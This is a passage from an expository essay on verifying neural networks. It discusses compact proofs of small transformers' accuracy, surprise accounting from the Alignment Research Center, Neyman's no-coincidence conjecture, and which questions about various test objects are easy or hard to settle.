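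The length of the shortest convincing argument for an answer is a better guide to how hard the answer is to verify than the length of the answer itself, since "yes" and "no" each take one bit however hard they are to check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the length of such arguments in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy.

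With lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one proof is to run the network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, lists. That gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that receives the most. A shorter proof can bound how reliably it does each of these steps, without running it on every list.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 strategies for proving that a small transformer reaches at least a certain accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more accurate account of how it works gave a stronger guarantee. But shortening a proof usually weakened the guarantee. Each part of the network deviates slightly from the account, in ways that follow no pattern. A short proof can't examine all these deviations, so it has to assume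 they combine in the worst possible way. In a large network, the accumulated allowance for error could make the guarantee meaningless.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine permutations of five objects. The proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every case, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for just under half of the networks. That is a small saving on a task with only 14,400 possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so a useful proof would have to save vastly more.

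### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has explored a weaker standard than proof. Hilton (2024) describes it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An explanation of a network's behaviour gets a score in bits:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains once one accepts it

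The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂ 1/p bits. The sum resembles a two-part description, but it describes one feature of the network's behaviour instead of all its weights. A good explanation makes the sum small.

Neyman (2025) poses a problem in *A computational no-coincidence principle* that illustrates how to measure unexplained surprise in bits. A circuit reversibly scrambles 30-bit strings, about a million (2²⁰) of which end in ten 0s. If the circuit behaved like a random scrambler, about one in 1,024 of those inputs would give an output that also ends in ten 0s, for a total of about 1,024. Under that assumption, the probability that none would is about one in 2¹⁴⁸⁰, so if none do, the unexplained surprise is about 1,480 bits.

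Someone then notices that the circuit always flips the last bit. Every input that ends in 0 must therefore give an output that ends in 1, and no surprise remains. If that explanation takes 50 bits, it cuts the total from 1,480 bits to 50 without changing the circuit or its K.

Neyman conjectures that something similar is always possible for large circuits of this kind. Whenever a circuit has this unlikely property, some reasonably short piece of advice should make a fast checker accept it. The checker may wrongly accept some circuits, but for 99% of random ones, no advice should make it accept. The conjecture doesn't require a proof for every circuit that has the property, so it could hold even if some of them have no short proof.

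A verifier in the strict sense couldn't accept such an explanation, because it can be persuasive and still be wrong. Surprise accounting also needs an assumption about what would have happened by chance, which is easy to state for a random circuit but much harder for a trained network. Still, surprise accounting starts from the behaviour people want explained, which no measure of the weights alone can do.

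### Easy and hard questions about the five objects

Each test object has questions that are easy to settle and others that are hard:

| Object | Easy to settle | Hard to settle |
|---|---|---|
| File of random weights | Are any of the weights exactly zero? | Does any input push a given output above a given value? |
| Lookup table of memorised data | Does it contain a certain phrase? | Are all its answers true? |
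| Short program that tries every program | Does every answer it returns pass the check? | Will it ever find an answer to a given problem? |
| End of the hash chain | Is it 256 bits long? | Is it really the result of a trillion computations? |
| Self-play network | Can it play an illegal move, if the program around it blocks them? | Does it ever throw away a winning position? |

A hard question about an object can also become easy without any change to the object. If the computer that ran the hash chain had produced a succinct proof as it ran, anyone could confirm the same 256 bits in moments.
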